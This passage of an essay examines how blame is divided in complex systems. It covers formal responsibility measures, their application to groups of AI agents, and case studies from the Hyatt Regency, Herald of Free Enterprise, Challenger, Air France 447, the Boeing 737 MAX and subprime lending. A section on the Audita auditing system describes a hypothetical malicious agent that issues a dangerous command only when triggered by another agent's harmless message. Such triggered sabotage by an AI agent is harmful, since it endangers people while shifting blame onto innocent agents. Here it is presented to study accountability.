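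The workers' degree falls for another reason. Each can truthfully say that the basement would have flooded anyway. Thompson rejected the excuse that someone else would have done it, but here it lowers a worker's degree of responsibility from 1 to 1/10 if nine colleagues are equally careless. Chockler and Halpern acknowledge that American tort law often assigns responsibility differently. If Suzy and Billy throw rocks that hit a $100 bottle simultaneously, and either rock would have broken it, each has degree 1/2. Yet under joint and several liability, the owner can recover the whole $100 from Suzy if Billy has no money.

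Chockler and Halpern suggest that "degree of criticality" might have been a better name for their measure. Engineers can use the measure to look for components whose failure alone would bring down a system. It is less convincing as a measure of blame, because how careless Suzy was seems to have little to do with whether other people were also careless.

Some authors also use "diffusion" to mean that more than one agent is responsible, which does not imply that each is less responsible. In an example from *Responsibility Gap and Diffusion in Sequential Decision-Making Mechanisms* (2025), the fish in a river die only if two factories both pollute it. Both do, and the paper calls this diffusion of responsibility. But either factory could have saved the fish, so each has degree 1. Naumov and Tao (2025), in *Diffusion of Responsibility in Collective Decision Making*, prove that two agents can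 avoid diffusion only if one of them decides alone, and that larger groups can avoid it only by choosing one member to decide. Having more than one responsible person may make it harder to hold any of them to account.

### Blame as expected responsibility

The degree of responsibility assumes the facts are known. Chockler and Halpern's definition of blame also accounts for what the person believed before acting. The degree of blame is the person's average degree of responsibility across the situations they thought possible, weighted by the probability they gave each one. Suppose ten marksmen fire at a prisoner, and only one rifle holds live bullets, but nobody knows which. The marksman with the live bullets has degree of responsibility 1 for the death and the other nine have 0. But each thought there was a 1 in 10 chance that the live bullets were his, so each has a degree of blame of 1/10.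 Chockler (2016) explains in *Causality and Responsibility for Formal Verification and Beyond* that a measure of responsibility that assumes full knowledge of the facts misses the part of blame that depends on the person's beliefs.

Suppose an inspector skips one of three checks on a part. An accident will happen only if all three fail, and she believes that each of the other two fails 1 time in 100. If those failures are independent, both checks fail with probability 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001. Her check would have mattered only in that case, but fully (with degree 1), so her blame is 0.0001. If the other two checks always fail together, perhaps because both rely on the same gauge, her check would have mattered 1 time in 100, and her blame is 0.01.

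With ten checks instead of three, her blame is 0.01 to the ninth power, or one in a billion billion, if the other nine fail independently, but still 0.01 if they always fail together. Blame in this sense can therefore shrink as a system grows, but only to the extent that the added safeguards fail independently. Lenders faced a similar question before the sub-prime crisis about whether mortgages would default one by one or many at once.

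If the accident happens, the inspector's degree of responsibility is 1 in all these cases, because her check would have prevented it. Her blame depends instead on the risk she thought she was taking.

This is the best formal support for step 4 of the argument from wide systems to thin blame. Someone who reasonably relies on nine good safeguards takes a smaller risk than someone who relies on none. But if all ten inspectors skip their checks because there are nine others, the checks will fail together, and an inspector who has reason to expect this can no longer treat them as independent. Her figure of 0.0001 also covers only one part. If she skips the check on 1,000 parts, the chance that at least one omission will matter is nearly 1 in 10.

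The calculation also depends on which beliefs go into it. Chockler and Halpern describe a doctor who gives a patient with high blood pressure a drug without knowing that it is dangerous for such patients. Based on the doctor's actual beliefs, his blame is 0. A lawyer could argue that he should have known, because the medical literature describes the danger, and that he should have measured the patient's blood pressure. Based on the beliefs he would then have had, his blame is high. The formula works with either set of beliefs, so a court would have to choose between them on other grounds.

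### When nobody could have helped alone

In *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility* (2018), Halpern and the cognitive scientist Max Kleiman-Weiner also take into account the cost of acting differently. To calculate the degree of blameworthiness, they start with how much more likely the harm was, given the person's beliefs, than it would have been under an alternative action. They multiply this difference by (N − C)/N, where C is the extra cost of the alternative and N sets how much cost matters. If a safer action would have cut the risk from 0.5 to 0.1 at an extra cost of 20, and N is 100, the degree is 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32. If Bob could have saved Tom only by giving up his own life, C is close to N, and Bob's blameworthiness for Tom's death is close to 0.

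This definition gives a strange result for large groups. Friedenberg and Halpern (2019), in *Blameworthiness in Multi-Agent Settings*, imagine 100 fishermen on a lake where all the fish will die if at least 10 of them overfish. Each expects at least 10 others to do so, and each overfishes. Since each reasonably believes that his own restraint would make almost no difference, each has a blameworthiness near 0. Yet the fishermen as a group are clearly to blame. (Their degree of responsibility is 1/91 each, because at least 91 of them would have had to hold back.)

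Friedenberg and Halpern respond by assessing the group first, asking how far it could have reduced the risk by coordinating, and at what cost. A group of fishermen deserves little blame if no two of them speak the same language, since coordination may then be hopeless, but a lot if they could easily have agreed to fine anyone who overfished. Unlike the individual calculation, this method accounts for the possibility that a fisherman who could not save the fish by fishing less could still have called a meeting.

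They then divide the group's blame among its members with the Shapley value. It is the only method that satisfies three conditions: the individual amounts must add up to the group's blame, they must not depend on how members are named, and a member who contributes more to the blame of every possible subgroup must not receive less blame. If the group's blame is 1 and the 100 fishermen are in identical positions, each gets 0.01. This is more than almost nothing, but it again results from dividing a fixed total.

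Friedenberg and Halpern recognise that the first condition is open to dispute. The philosopher David Cooper argued in 1968 that a group's responsibility cannot always be divided among its members, just as we cannot say how much of a stew's flavour comes from each ingredient. On his view, the members' shares may add up to less than the group's total. By contrast, accomplices to murder can each be fully guilty, in which case their shares add up to more than 1.

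Even with a fixed total, individual blame depends on more than the size of the group. In another of their examples, five members of a seven-person committee vote against a bill that everyone agrees should pass. One of the five thought each colleague had a 60% chance of voting yes, and that members could raise those chances by pressuring one another. Her blameworthiness is about 0.073, but it would have been 0.120 if changing her own vote had been a quarter as burdensome. If she had thought pressure worked less well, the group's blame would have fallen from 0.390 to 0.317, but hers would have risen slightly to 0.079 because her own vote would have mattered more. If she had voted yes with the same beliefs, her blameworthiness would still have been 0.022, presumably because she could have done more to persuade the others.

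### Applying the measures to AI agents

Researchers have recently begun to use these measures on groups of AI agents, and they disagree about whether the shares must sum to a fixed total. *Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems* (Mu and Najib, 2026) uses the Shapley value. In its example, two self-driving cars approach an icy junction and crash because neither brakes. Had both braked, the first would have failed to stop with probability 0.2 and the second with probability 0.6. They would have crashed only if both had failed, with probability 0.12, so the Shapley value divides the remaining 0.88 between the cars.

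The chance of a crash would have been 0.6 if only the second car had braked, and 0.2 if only the first had. The first car's decision not to brake therefore adds 0.48 to the risk if the second brakes and 0.8 if it does not, an average of 0.64. The same calculation gives the second car 0.24. The first car's share is larger because it had the better chance of stopping. Mu and Najib say they are not formalising moral responsibility, and their method does not account for whether either car had a duty to give way.

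*Causal Agent Replay* (2026) applies the Shapley value to the steps of an AI agent's failed run, again dividing a fixed total. *CAM* (2026) adapts the degree of responsibility to measure which features matter most in systems where several AI agents write code together. Both are useful for finding what to repair, which requires no judgement about blame.

In *Responsible Agentic AI Requires Explicit Provenance*, Hu, Huang and colleagues (2026) propose dividing responsibility among the people and companies behind agentic AI systems. Each party's share is proportional to how much its decisions raised the probability of the harm, provided it could reasonably have foreseen that harm. The shares, plus a remainder for institutions, must sum to 1. Foreseeability depends on what a reasonably informed party in that role should have anticipated, so nobody can avoid responsibility by keeping poor records.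 Every party that made a real and foreseeable contribution must receive a share greater than zero.

That safeguard is limited, because a share can be above zero and still be tiny, and with a fixed total it may shrink whenever someone adds another responsible party. The scheme also works poorly when any one failure is enough to cause the harm. If ten companies each make an error that would have caused the harm alone, removing one company's error leaves the probability of harm at 1. Each company's measured contribution is therefore 0, and the whole amount passes to the institutional remainder. Hu and colleagues would hold an institution responsible for that remainder only if it could have closed the gap and failed to, so nobody might be responsible even though all ten companies were careless. The degree of responsibility would at least give each company 1/10.

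### Duties and roles

A modeler has to decide who counts as a contributor before calculating anyone's share. Thousands of strangers could, with enough effort, have examined the cracked part, and a model that included them would give each one a degree of 1. We leave them out because checking the part was not their job. The shares also depend on how detailed the model is. If Suzy's rock reaches the bottle just before Billy's, a model that records only who threw gives each a degree of 1/2, while a model that also records whose rock hit gives Billy 0.

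Du and Chen (2026), in *Audita*, address this by separating causation from duty. Their system audits groups of language models and robots, using signed records of the messages between them. It gives each agent a degree of responsibility in Chockler and Halpern's sense, and the degrees need not sum to one. It then checks separately whether the agent breached a declared duty. An agent is culpable only if it helped to cause the harm and breached such a duty. An omission, such as a supervisor's failure to order a halt, counts as a possible cause only if the supervisor had a duty to act.

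One of their hypothetical attacks shows why they need the second test. A malicious agent waits for a harmless message from another agent and issues a dangerous command only if that message arrives. The harm would not have happened without the harmless message, so its sender has degree 1 despite having done nothing wrong. No measure of causal responsibility alone can clear the sender, because the message was a cause.

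When Du and Chen held the causal facts fixed and varied only the standard of duty, their finding about who was culpable changed in 69.8% of cases. They also ran groups of language models on school mathematics problems with planted faults. In 95–98% of the failures, the model that made the error was a joint cause with the model that combined the answers, which would have prevented the failure if it had done its job properly. These figures come from their own tests and depend on the duties they chose, so they may not carry over to other systems. But they make it hard to believe that a causal calculation alone can settle culpability.

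Du and Chen's system still needs someone to write the list of duties, and an agent that complied with everything on the list cannot be found culpable. This is a particular problem for the duty to find out. Under such a system, an inspector who never asks whether the other two checks rely on the same gauge has breached nothing unless someone had already listed asking as one of her duties.

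## Case reports from engineering failures

Two walkways fell in the lobby of the Hyatt Regency hotel in Kansas City, Missouri, on 17 July 1981, killing 114 people and injuring more than 200. The dispute that followed was about who had been responsible for checking a steel connection. Of the five disasters below, this one has the narrowest system boundary, since nearly everyone with a significant role worked for one engineering firm or one steel fabricator. The Boeing 737 MAX case has the widest, which includes a manufacturer, two airlines and a national regulator.

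### The Hyatt Regency walkways

The fourth-floor walkway hung from the ceiling on steel rods, and the second-floor walkway hung directly below it. In the original design, each rod ran from the ceiling through the upper walkway and down to the lower one, so each walkway's weight rested directly on the rod. The fabricator, Havens Steel, replaced each long rod with two shorter ones, one from the ceiling to the upper walkway and another from the upper walkway to the lower. The rods from the ceiling carried the same weight as before, but their connections to the upper walkway now carried the weight of both walkways instead of one. The National Bureau of Standards, the federal laboratory that investigated, found that even the original connection would have held only about 60% of the load that the city's building code required. The changed connection could hold only about half that percentage.

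Havens said it had phoned the structural engineers for approval, but the engineers disputed this. Either way, the fabricator's drawings showed the two-rod version, and the engineering firm stamped them as approved without calculating the load on the connection. The firm also had a warning when part of the lobby roof fell during construction in 1979, after which the firm undertook to review the steel connections.

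Prosecutors brought no criminal charges. Missouri's licensing board pursued Jack Gillum, whose engineer's seal was on the structural drawings, and Daniel Duncan, who ran the project for him. The two engineers argued that fabricators customarily design such connections. An administrative judge found both men grossly negligent, reasoning that an engineer cannot delegate that responsibility. Both lost their Missouri licences, and a state appeals court upheld the decision in 1988. At least two companies had handled the drawings, but Missouri law already made the engineer who sealed a plan answerable for it, so the board did not have to work out whose duty the check had been. The rule is a weaker guide to how much blame Gillum deserved, because he had left the detailed review to others and was held responsible partly because of his role.

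### The *Herald of Free Enterprise*

The ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* left Zeebrugge on 6 March 1987 with its bow doors open. Water ran onto the car deck, the ship capsized within minutes, and 193 people died. The assistant bosun, whose job was to close the doors, was asleep in his cabin. The chief officer, who had to make sure they were closed, had left for the bridge. The captain could not see the doors from there and, following the company's practice, assumed the ship was ready because no one had reported a problem.

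Mr Justice Sheen, who led the public inquiry, traced the fault to the company's management. Another of the company's ferries had sailed with its doors open in 1983. Captains had asked for a light on the bridge to show whether the doors were shut, and managers had answered with sarcasm. Sheen wrote that the "disease of sloppiness" had infected the company from top to bottom. But he could impose penalties only on the ship's officers. He suspended the captain's certificate for one year and the chief officer's for two.

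Prosecutors then charged the operating company, by then called P&O European Ferries (Dover), and seven individuals with manslaughter. Before the trial, the judge accepted that a company could commit manslaughter, which English law had left in doubt. But in October 1990 he stopped the case, directing the jury to acquit the company and five of the individuals. The prosecution dropped the charges against the other two. Under the "identification doctrine", a company was guilty only if someone senior enough to count as its directing mind was personally guilty, so the prosecution could not combine one manager's failure to pass on a warning with another's failure to ask for one.

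Under this doctrine, step 4 of the argument from wide systems to thin blame held in court. The owner of a small firm gives the orders and is often on site, so a prosecutor can easily show what he knew and did. In a large company the directors rarely take part in the work, and each fault lies with someone too junior to count under the doctrine. The first company an English court convicted of manslaughter, in 1994, was OLL Ltd, a small business whose activity centre had run a canoe trip on which four teenagers died. Its managing director also went to prison.

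### The Corporate Manslaughter and Corporate Homicide Act 2007

The Corporate Manslaughter and Corporate Homicide Act 2007, Parliament's response to the *Herald* case, came into force in April 2008, more than 17 years after the trial collapsed. Under the Act, an organisation is guilty if the way it manages or organises its activities causes a death and amounts to a gross breach of a duty of care, meaning conduct far below what one could reasonably expect. Prosecutors no longer have to find one guilty director, and they can combine the failings of several people. A jury may also consider whether attitudes or accepted practices in the organisation, like the many that Sheen's report described, encouraged the failure.

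The Act applies only if senior management's part in organising the activity was a substantial element of the breach. It creates no offence for individuals, who can be prosecuted only under the older law of gross negligence manslaughter.

The first conviction under the Act came in 2011, against Cotswold Geotechnical Holdings, a company with eight employees, after a trench collapsed on a young geologist. The court fined it £385,000, more than its annual turnover. Ministers had expected 10 to 13 additional cases a year, but the Act produced fewer than 30 convictions in its first ten years. Nearly all were of small or medium-sized firms, so the Act has not yet had much effect on companies the size of P&O.

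The restriction to senior management is one likely reason, because in a small firm senior managers are still the people on site. But large companies may also have better safety systems, and prosecutors may prefer to charge them under ordinary health and safety law, where they only need to show that the company exposed people to a risk. Conviction counts therefore don't prove that large companies escape because of their size. A fair test would compare large and small firms whose management was equally bad.

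### *Challenger* and the normalisation of deviance

The space shuttle *Challenger* broke up 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing its crew of seven. Cold had stiffened a rubber O-ring, which failed to seal a joint in one of the booster rockets. The night before, engineers at Morton Thiokol, the contractor that made the boosters, had advised against launching with the seals below 53°F, the temperature of the coldest earlier launch. NASA managers challenged the advice. Thiokol's managers then discussed it among themselves, overruled their engineers and recommended the launch.

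The presidential commission that investigated the 1986 Challenger accident found that NASA and Thiokol had known of damage to the O-rings since the second shuttle flight, in 1981. It also found that the senior NASA officials who gave the final approval had not heard about the engineers' objections to launching. Nobody faced criminal charges. Several managers retired or changed jobs, and Thiokol gave up $10 million in fees.

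In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan concluded that the people involved mostly followed NASA's rules but changed their standard of acceptable risk in steps too small to alarm them. She had expected to find something like what many people had concluded, that managers knowingly risked seven lives to keep to a schedule. The first damage to an O-ring departed from what the design predicted. Engineers analysed it, judged that the joint had enough margin, and recorded the risk as acceptable. The next flight with similar damage then looked normal, and slightly worse damage needed only a slightly larger allowance. Vaughan called this process the "normalisation of deviance".

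Her account weakens the charge of recklessness, which requires awareness of the risk. It weakens a charge of negligence much less, since a competent engineer ought to notice when a standard keeps moving in one direction. It also fits the night before the launch badly, because by then several engineers had noticed and said so. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026), a paper on what AI developers could learn from earlier disasters, treats the launch as a limit case because the engineers were free to object, and did so repeatedly, but had no power to make anyone act on their objections. The paper concludes that an organisation has to agree beforehand which concerns will be decisive.

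### Air France 447

On 1 June 2009 an Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris met ice crystals that blocked its Pitot probes, the tubes that measure airspeed. The speed readings stopped agreeing, the autopilot disconnected, and the controls switched to a mode with fewer automatic protections. The captain had already left the cockpit to two copilots, according to AINonline's *BEA Releases Air France 447 Accident Final Report* (2012). The crew climbed until the wings stalled, and the aircraft fell into the Atlantic with 228 people on board. The *Final Report* (2012) of the BEA, the French accident investigation bureau, lists the crew's destabilising inputs right after the icing, then their failure to connect the missing speed readings with the procedure for that fault.

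The pilots were dead, so the criminal case concerned the two companies, Air France and Airbus. According to a timeline from Cour d'appel de Paris (2026), investigating judges dismissed the case in 2019, an appeal panel sent it to trial in 2021, and a criminal court acquitted both companies in April 2023. The court still found both negligent. *French court clears Air France, Airbus over Rio-Paris plane crash* reports four negligent acts by Airbus and one by Air France, while The Jakarta Post's *French court acquits Air France, Airbus over 2009 Rio-Paris crash* (2023) reports two by Air France. The judge held that these acts had probably contributed to the crash, but that a probable causal link was not enough for a conviction. The companies remained liable under civil law.

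On 21 May 2026 the Paris Court of Appeal reversed the acquittals and convicted both companies of involuntary manslaughter. Cour d'appel de Paris' *Les fautes retenues* (2026) sets out six faults. Airbus had:

- not added a cockpit message explaining the cause of the failure in its first seconds, although it knew of earlier incidents in which all three probes had iced up;
- not introduced its stall recovery procedure before the accident;
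- kept the fault in the category "major" when "hazardous" would have allowed regulators to order corrections and ground aircraft;
- delayed telling airlines what it knew.

Air France had not trained its crews well enough for such a failure and had made too little use of its own pilots' reports of icing in 2008 and 2009.

The judges found that each fault had contributed to the deaths in an "indirect, but certain" way. They rejected Airbus's argument that only the pilots' errors had caused the crash. The presiding judge said that the lower court had ignored the causal chain that included the pilots' actions, according to Boursorama's *Crash du Rio-Paris* (2026). The two courts therefore agreed about much of the negligence but disagreed about how far back in that chain a fault could be and still count as a certain cause. Companies can be convicted on such findings partly because, since 2000,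 French law has required a deliberate or especially serious fault to convict a person who caused a death only indirectly, but only ordinary negligence to convict a company.

According to The Standard's *Air France, Airbus convicted of manslaughter in 2009 Paris-Rio crash*, the court also called the companies "solely and entirely responsible" for the crash. That is hard to reconcile with six indirect contributions, and it treats responsibility as a fixed amount, so that holding the companies responsible requires clearing the crew. If the crew made mistakes that their training should have prevented, both they and the companies contributed.

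Each company received the maximum fine of €225,000. Together, the fines come to about €2,000 for each person who died, and CNA's *Airbus, Air France found guilty of manslaughter over 2009 Atlantic crash* puts each fine at a few minutes of company revenue. Airbus' *AF447 Flight* (2026) announces an appeal to the Court of Cassation, which reviews questions of law, and points out that the judgment contradicts both the 2019 dismissal and the 2023 acquittal. Air France has also appealed, according to Boursorama's *France-Condamnées en appel pour le crash Rio-Paris, Airbus et Air France*.

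### The Boeing 737 MAX

A Lion Air 737 MAX crashed off Indonesia in October 2018, killing 189 people, and an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed in March 2019, killing 157. On both flights, a faulty sensor wrongly indicated that the nose was too high. The Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), software that Boeing had added to the new model, relied on one sensor at a time and responded by repeatedly pushing the nose down. WTOP News' *US appeals court denies bid from families of Boeing 737 Max crash* (2026) notes that Boeing had marketed the MAX as an update that would need little extra pilot training. The Lion Air pilots' manuals did not mention MCAS.

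The Justice Department did not charge anyone with the deaths. In January 2021 it charged Boeing with conspiracy to defraud the United States, alleging that two employees had misled the Federal Aviation Administration about changes to MCAS. Boeing admitted responsibility for those acts in a deferred prosecution agreement, under which the government would drop the charge if the company met its terms. Prosecutors also charged Mark Forkner, Boeing's former chief technical pilot for the MAX, with fraud, and a jury acquitted him in March 2022. Dennis Muilenburg, Boeing's former chief executive, did not admit wrongdoing but paid $1 million that year to settle a civil claim that he had misled investors.

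In May 2024 the Justice Department said that Boeing had broken the agreement. Boeing then agreed to plead guilty, but Judge Reed O'Connor rejected the plea deal in December. In May 2025 the department agreed not to prosecute. Boeing would pay a $243.6 million fine, add $444.5 million to a fund for the victims' families and spend $455 million on compliance and safety, according to Newsmax's *Appeals Court Upholds Dismissal of Boeing Criminal Case* (2026).

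*Memorandum Opinion and Order* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Texas, 2025), O'Connor's decision to dismiss the charge, contains an unusually clear example of blame passing in a circle. The technical pilot had mainly defended himself as a scapegoat for Boeing's corporate culture. The government then cited his acquittal as a reason to fear that a jury would acquit Boeing too. O'Connor called this risk "unserious", because the pilot had escaped conviction by blaming Boeing, and Boeing had signed a confession. He also thought the deal failed to secure enough accountability to keep the flying public safe, partly because Boeing would choose its own compliance consultant. But he had no power to refuse the dismissal merely because he disagreed with it.

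Some of the families challenged the dismissal, but in *In re Naoise Connolly Ryan* (2026), the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Fifth Circuit held that prosecutors had consulted the families adequately and that it had no jurisdiction to review the dismissal itself. In May 2026, the court refused to rehear the case (Curley, 2026, *5th Circ. Won't Rehear DOJ's Dropped Boeing Criminal Case*). As a result, no criminal court has convicted anyone over the MAX. Boeing has still paid into two funds for families, which AVweb's *Boeing 737 MAX Victim-Fund Payments Set To Begin* puts at $944.5 million in total, or about $2.7 million for each person who died. Families have also sued separately.

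### Three methods of accident analysis

Investigators can use several methods to look for causes beyond the actions of the last person at the controls, and each defines the system's boundary differently.

The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that some technologies will have accidents however carefully people run them. These systems are complex, so small failures can combine in ways nobody planned for. They are also tightly coupled, so one event triggers the next before anyone can step in. Air France 447 had both features. When the measured speed fell below 60 knots, the computers treated the readings as invalid and silenced the stall warning, although the aircraft was deep in a stall. When the pilot correctly lowered the nose, the readings became valid again and the warning came back, so lowering the nose seemed to cause the problem. About four and a half minutes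 passed between the loss of the autopilot and the impact.

Perrow considered it a mistake to call such an accident "pilot error", because the crew faced a situation that made sense only afterwards. He instead criticized the people who choose to build and run such systems. His theory fits only part of this crash. The stall warning's behaviour surprised the crew, but the kind of icing that began the sequence had occurred repeatedly in the previous year. Perrow applied the term "normal accident" sparingly, and he refused to use it for the 2008 financial crisis.

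James Reason, a British psychologist, pictured an organisation's defences as slices of Swiss cheese. Each slice has holes, and an accident happens when the holes line up. He distinguished "active failures" by people at the scene from "latent conditions" that managers and designers created earlier. The *Herald* had at least four slices. The assistant bosun should have closed the doors, the chief officer should have checked them, the captain should have asked for a report, and a warning light would have caught all three mistakes if the company had fitted one. The first three holes were active failures, though the company's habit of assuming all was well unless someone reported a problem had made the third much more likely. The missing light was a latent condition. Under Reason's model, the managers are therefore at fault as well as the crew.

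Kroll and colleagues object that the Swiss cheese model assumes failures are random. The *Herald*'s failures were linked, because the same managers had set the crew's duties, tolerated the habit of silence and refused to install the light. The safeguards shared a weakness, as did the inspectors' checks that all relied on one gauge.

The engineer Nancy Leveson treats safety as a problem of control. In her method, an analyst maps everyone who controls part of the system, from operators to legislators, and asks what each was supposed to control, what information they received, and what they believed about the state of the system. In the case of the 737 MAX, people at every level had mistaken beliefs about the aircraft. At the lowest level, the MCAS software acted on one false reading. The pilots were meant to correct it, but they had never heard of it and so could not understand what it was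 doing. The FAA decided what the manuals and training had to cover based on Boeing's description of MCAS, which Boeing's employees had not updated after engineers made the software active at lower speeds. Kroll and colleagues add that Boeing pointed regulators to a similar system on a military tanker as sufficient evidence that MCAS was safe, although the two systems differed in important ways.

Leveson wants analysts to put blame aside because people who fear it hide information. Yet her method produces the most useful material of the three for judging culpability. It records what each person could control and what they knew, the two conditions for culpability. Like any diagram, it cannot show how much each person should have known.

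The choice of method partly determines who is considered for blame. Perrow would have found little of interest in the *Herald*, since there was no mystery in a ship sailing with its doors open, and the case would have remained one of careless people and bad management. In 1997 Jens Rasmussen, the Danish safety researcher on whose work Leveson built, published a map of the same accident. It included separate decisions about the ship's design, the harbour, the cargo, passenger numbers and the timetable, made by people who mostly could not see how their choices affected one another's. Among them were designers and port officials whom no prosecutor charged. As with Vaught and the drug cabinet, including them did not change what the chief officer could have done at the bow doors.

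### The moral crumple zone

Blame for a failure in a large system can also fall on one person. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish introduced the term "moral crumple zone" for a human operator who takes the blame for a failure they had little control over, which protects the reputation of the technology and its makers.

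Air France 447 is one of her main examples. Kroll and colleagues quote her as saying that the causes lay in the interaction between the crew and the automation, which no certificate covered. The autopilot had not malfunctioned in any way that its certification recognised, so the pilots were the only remaining part of the system that could have malfunctioned. Kroll and colleagues add the examples of the test driver in Uber's fatal 2018 crash and the operators at Chernobyl. They also note an older finding that people who only supervise a machine lose track of what it is doing and become poor at taking over from it.

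For 17 years the Air France crash followed Elish's pattern, with both companies maintaining that pilot error was the main cause. The 2026 judgment ended that pattern, and the French pilots' union, SNPL, welcomed the convictions in *Crash du vol AF447* (2026) as an essential step in recognising who was responsible. But the crew had more control than the image of a crumple zone suggests. The appeal court cited experts who thought the aircraft was still recoverable at 35,000 feet. It used this evidence against Airbus, reasoning that a proper stall procedure would have allowed the crew to react correctly. The pilots had the physical means to save the aircraft but, on the court's findings, lacked the training to use them, so they helped cause the crash but bear much less blame for it.

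Operators do not always take the blame. In his inquiry into the *Herald*, Sheen could have blamed only the man asleep in his cabin, but he went on to condemn the whole company. Forkner was not an operator, but he was the only Boeing employee to stand trial over the crashes. He told the jury that he was a scapegoat, and they acquitted him. Juries give no reasons, so we cannot know whether that argument persuaded them.

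### What people knew beforehand

Kroll and colleagues argue that people usually knew of the hazards behind major disasters beforehand and did not act on them for organisational, political or economic reasons. One of their examples is Silicon Valley Bank. Its risk department ran a test showing that a rise in interest rates would hurt the bank's bond holdings, and then changed the model's assumptions. About two and a half years later, losses on those bonds set off the run that destroyed the bank.

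All five engineering cases included a warning. Part of the Hyatt's roof had fallen, a sister ship had sailed with its doors open, NASA had known of damaged O-rings for more than four years, Air France's pilots had reported icing, and the Lion Air crash came more than four months before the Ethiopian one. It would therefore be a poor excuse for any of the organisations to say that nobody could have known.

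Scattered knowledge may still be a good excuse for particular people. Kroll and colleagues describe knowledge of *Challenger*'s O-ring problem as scattered among teams at NASA and its contractors. The officials who gave the final approval did not know that engineers had objected, because the managers below them withheld the objection. The excuse fails for those managers. For the officials, it depends on whether they should have asked, as Thompson's test requires, and on whether NASA's procedures gave them reason to trust the information they received.

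The claim also seems to conflict with another part of the same paper. Following Perrow, Kroll and colleagues say that accidents can happen when every component works as intended, and that designers who had foreseen the failure would probably have removed it. The two positions are compatible if people know of a hazard in general but not the particular way it could lead to disaster. Airbus knew that probes iced up but may not have foreseen a crew struggling with an intermittent stall warning. General knowledge is enough under Thompson's test, because a company that knows its probes ice up has reason to train crews for it.

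### Selection and hindsight

Across these five cases, blame did not decrease steadily as the number of contributors grew. Two engineers lost their licences in the case with the fewest contributors, nobody faced charges over *Challenger*, and two companies stand convicted over Air France 447, which had many more contributors. The legal rule in force seems to have mattered more than the number of contributors. An engineer's seal, the directing-mind test, the French rule on indirect causes and American prosecutors' discretion each explain much of one outcome.

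Five cases cannot establish this, however. They come from three countries and four decades, and they are famous partly because someone investigated them at length and found a story worth teaching. Accidents with less dramatic causes, or in which the inquiry found nothing to criticise, rarely become case studies. Kroll and colleagues' claim that people usually knew of the hazards has the same weakness. Their examples illustrate the claim well but are not a sample from which anyone could estimate how often it is true.

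Hindsight makes the problem worse. Once investigators know how a disaster ended, they can search the files for the memo that predicted it, and that memo looks far more important than it did among hundreds of others. To judge whether someone should have acted on a warning, we would need to know how many similar warnings came to nothing, and accident reports seldom include that number. The Air France investigation was a partial exception, because investigators also studied earlier flights that had lost their speed readings at altitude and landed safely. Many of those crews had not followed the official procedure either, so this crew's failure to follow it looks ordinary and cannot explain the crash on its own.

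Averted harms are even harder to find, since when an engineer stops a bad design there is no accident to study and usually no inquiry. Kroll and colleagues offer one rough comparison, the US Navy's safety programme for submarine hulls. They report that the only covered submarine lost since the programme began was the *Scorpion*, whose overhaul the Navy had cut short to return it to service. This record suggests that an organisation can control a known hazard for decades, though a comparison over time cannot separate the programme's effect from the effects of other changes.

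Thiokol's engineers had the same difficulty the night before the *Challenger* launch. The discussion centred on flights with damaged O-rings. Some of those flights had been warm and others cold, so temperature seemed to make little difference. When the commission later included the flights without damage, it found that O-rings had been damaged on only three of the 20 flights with seals at 66°F or above, but on all four at 63°F or below.

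## The sub-prime crisis as a case

The 2008 financial crisis arose in a much wider system than any of those engineering failures did. American lenders had made millions of sub-prime mortgages, high-interest home loans to people with weak credit records. Banks turned the loans into securities and sold them around the world. When American house prices fell after 2006, the losses destroyed or nearly destroyed some of the largest financial firms. Congress set up a ten-member panel, the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, to explain the crisis. By the time it published its report in January 2011, about four million American families had lost their homes.

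### One mortgage from borrower to regulator

A hypothetical borrower takes out a $250,000 sub-prime loan on a house in Bakersfield, California, in 2006. Prices there had been rising so fast, a local property broker told the Commission, that speculators sometimes resold a house before they had finished buying it. Her payments are low for two years and then jump. She knows her income but may not understand how high the payments will go, and she expects to refinance or sell at a profit before they rise. If she can do neither, she loses the house.

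Independent mortgage brokers arranged about 65% of sub-prime loans in 2005, according to Berndt, Hollifield and Sandas. The borrower paid the broker a fee, and the lender added a "yield spread premium", which was typically larger if she accepted a higher interest rate than she qualified for. The broker had met her and could ask for her payslips, so nobody later in the chain was better placed to know whether she could pay, but the broker lost nothing if she defaulted. Abuses of the premium were publicly known by January 2002, when the Senate Committee on Banking, Housing, and Urban Affairs held a hearing on them, published as *Predatory Mortgage Lending Practices* (2003).

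The lender put up the money and usually sold the loan within weeks, so it earned more by lending more. In 2005, Countrywide and Washington Mutual asked for little or no documentation on 68% of their "option ARM" loans, according to PBS's *Financial crisis commission strikes some common ground*. These loans let borrowers pay so little each month that their debt grew. Countrywide's executives recognised in September 2004 that many of the company's loans could have "catastrophic consequences", the Commission found, but they kept making such loans. Lenders bore some of the losses, because they had promised to buy back loans that failed early. Demands to buy back loans helped to bankrupt New Century, one of the largest lenders, in 2007.

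A Wall Street bank then bought the Bakersfield loan with thousands of others, sold claims on the borrowers' payments, and collected fees. Banks hired Clayton Holdings to check samples of the loans. According to the Commission, Clayton found that 28% of the loans it checked from January 2006 to June 2007 did not meet the lenders' own standards, and the banks accepted 39% of those anyway. The prospectuses given to investors did not include these results. Banks also kept many of the claims that looked safest, and lost heavily on them. Citigroup's chief executive told the Commission that he would have seen no reason to look closely at a $40 billion holding of such claims.

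The bank paid a rating agency to grade the claims, and could take its business to a competitor if it disliked the grades. Moody's earned 44% of its 2006 revenue from rating such products. That year it gave its top rating, triple-A, to 30 mortgage securities every working day, and later downgraded 83% of them. *Wall Street and the Financial Crisis*, a Senate investigation, found that analysts at Moody's and its competitor Standard & Poor's knew that lending standards were slipping. When the market collapsed, the agencies lost this revenue and their share prices fell by about half. Witt (2010), who had worked at Moody's, told the Commission that the agencies were scapegoats, since almost every major participant had missed the size of the housing bubble. His point about the bubble is fair, but the banks paid the agencies specifically to judge this risk for people who could not judge it themselves.

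Pension funds, insurers and foreign banks bought the claims because they wanted something as safe as a government bond but with a slightly higher return. They had a rating and a prospectus, and few of them examined the loans. They took most of the losses that the banks did not.

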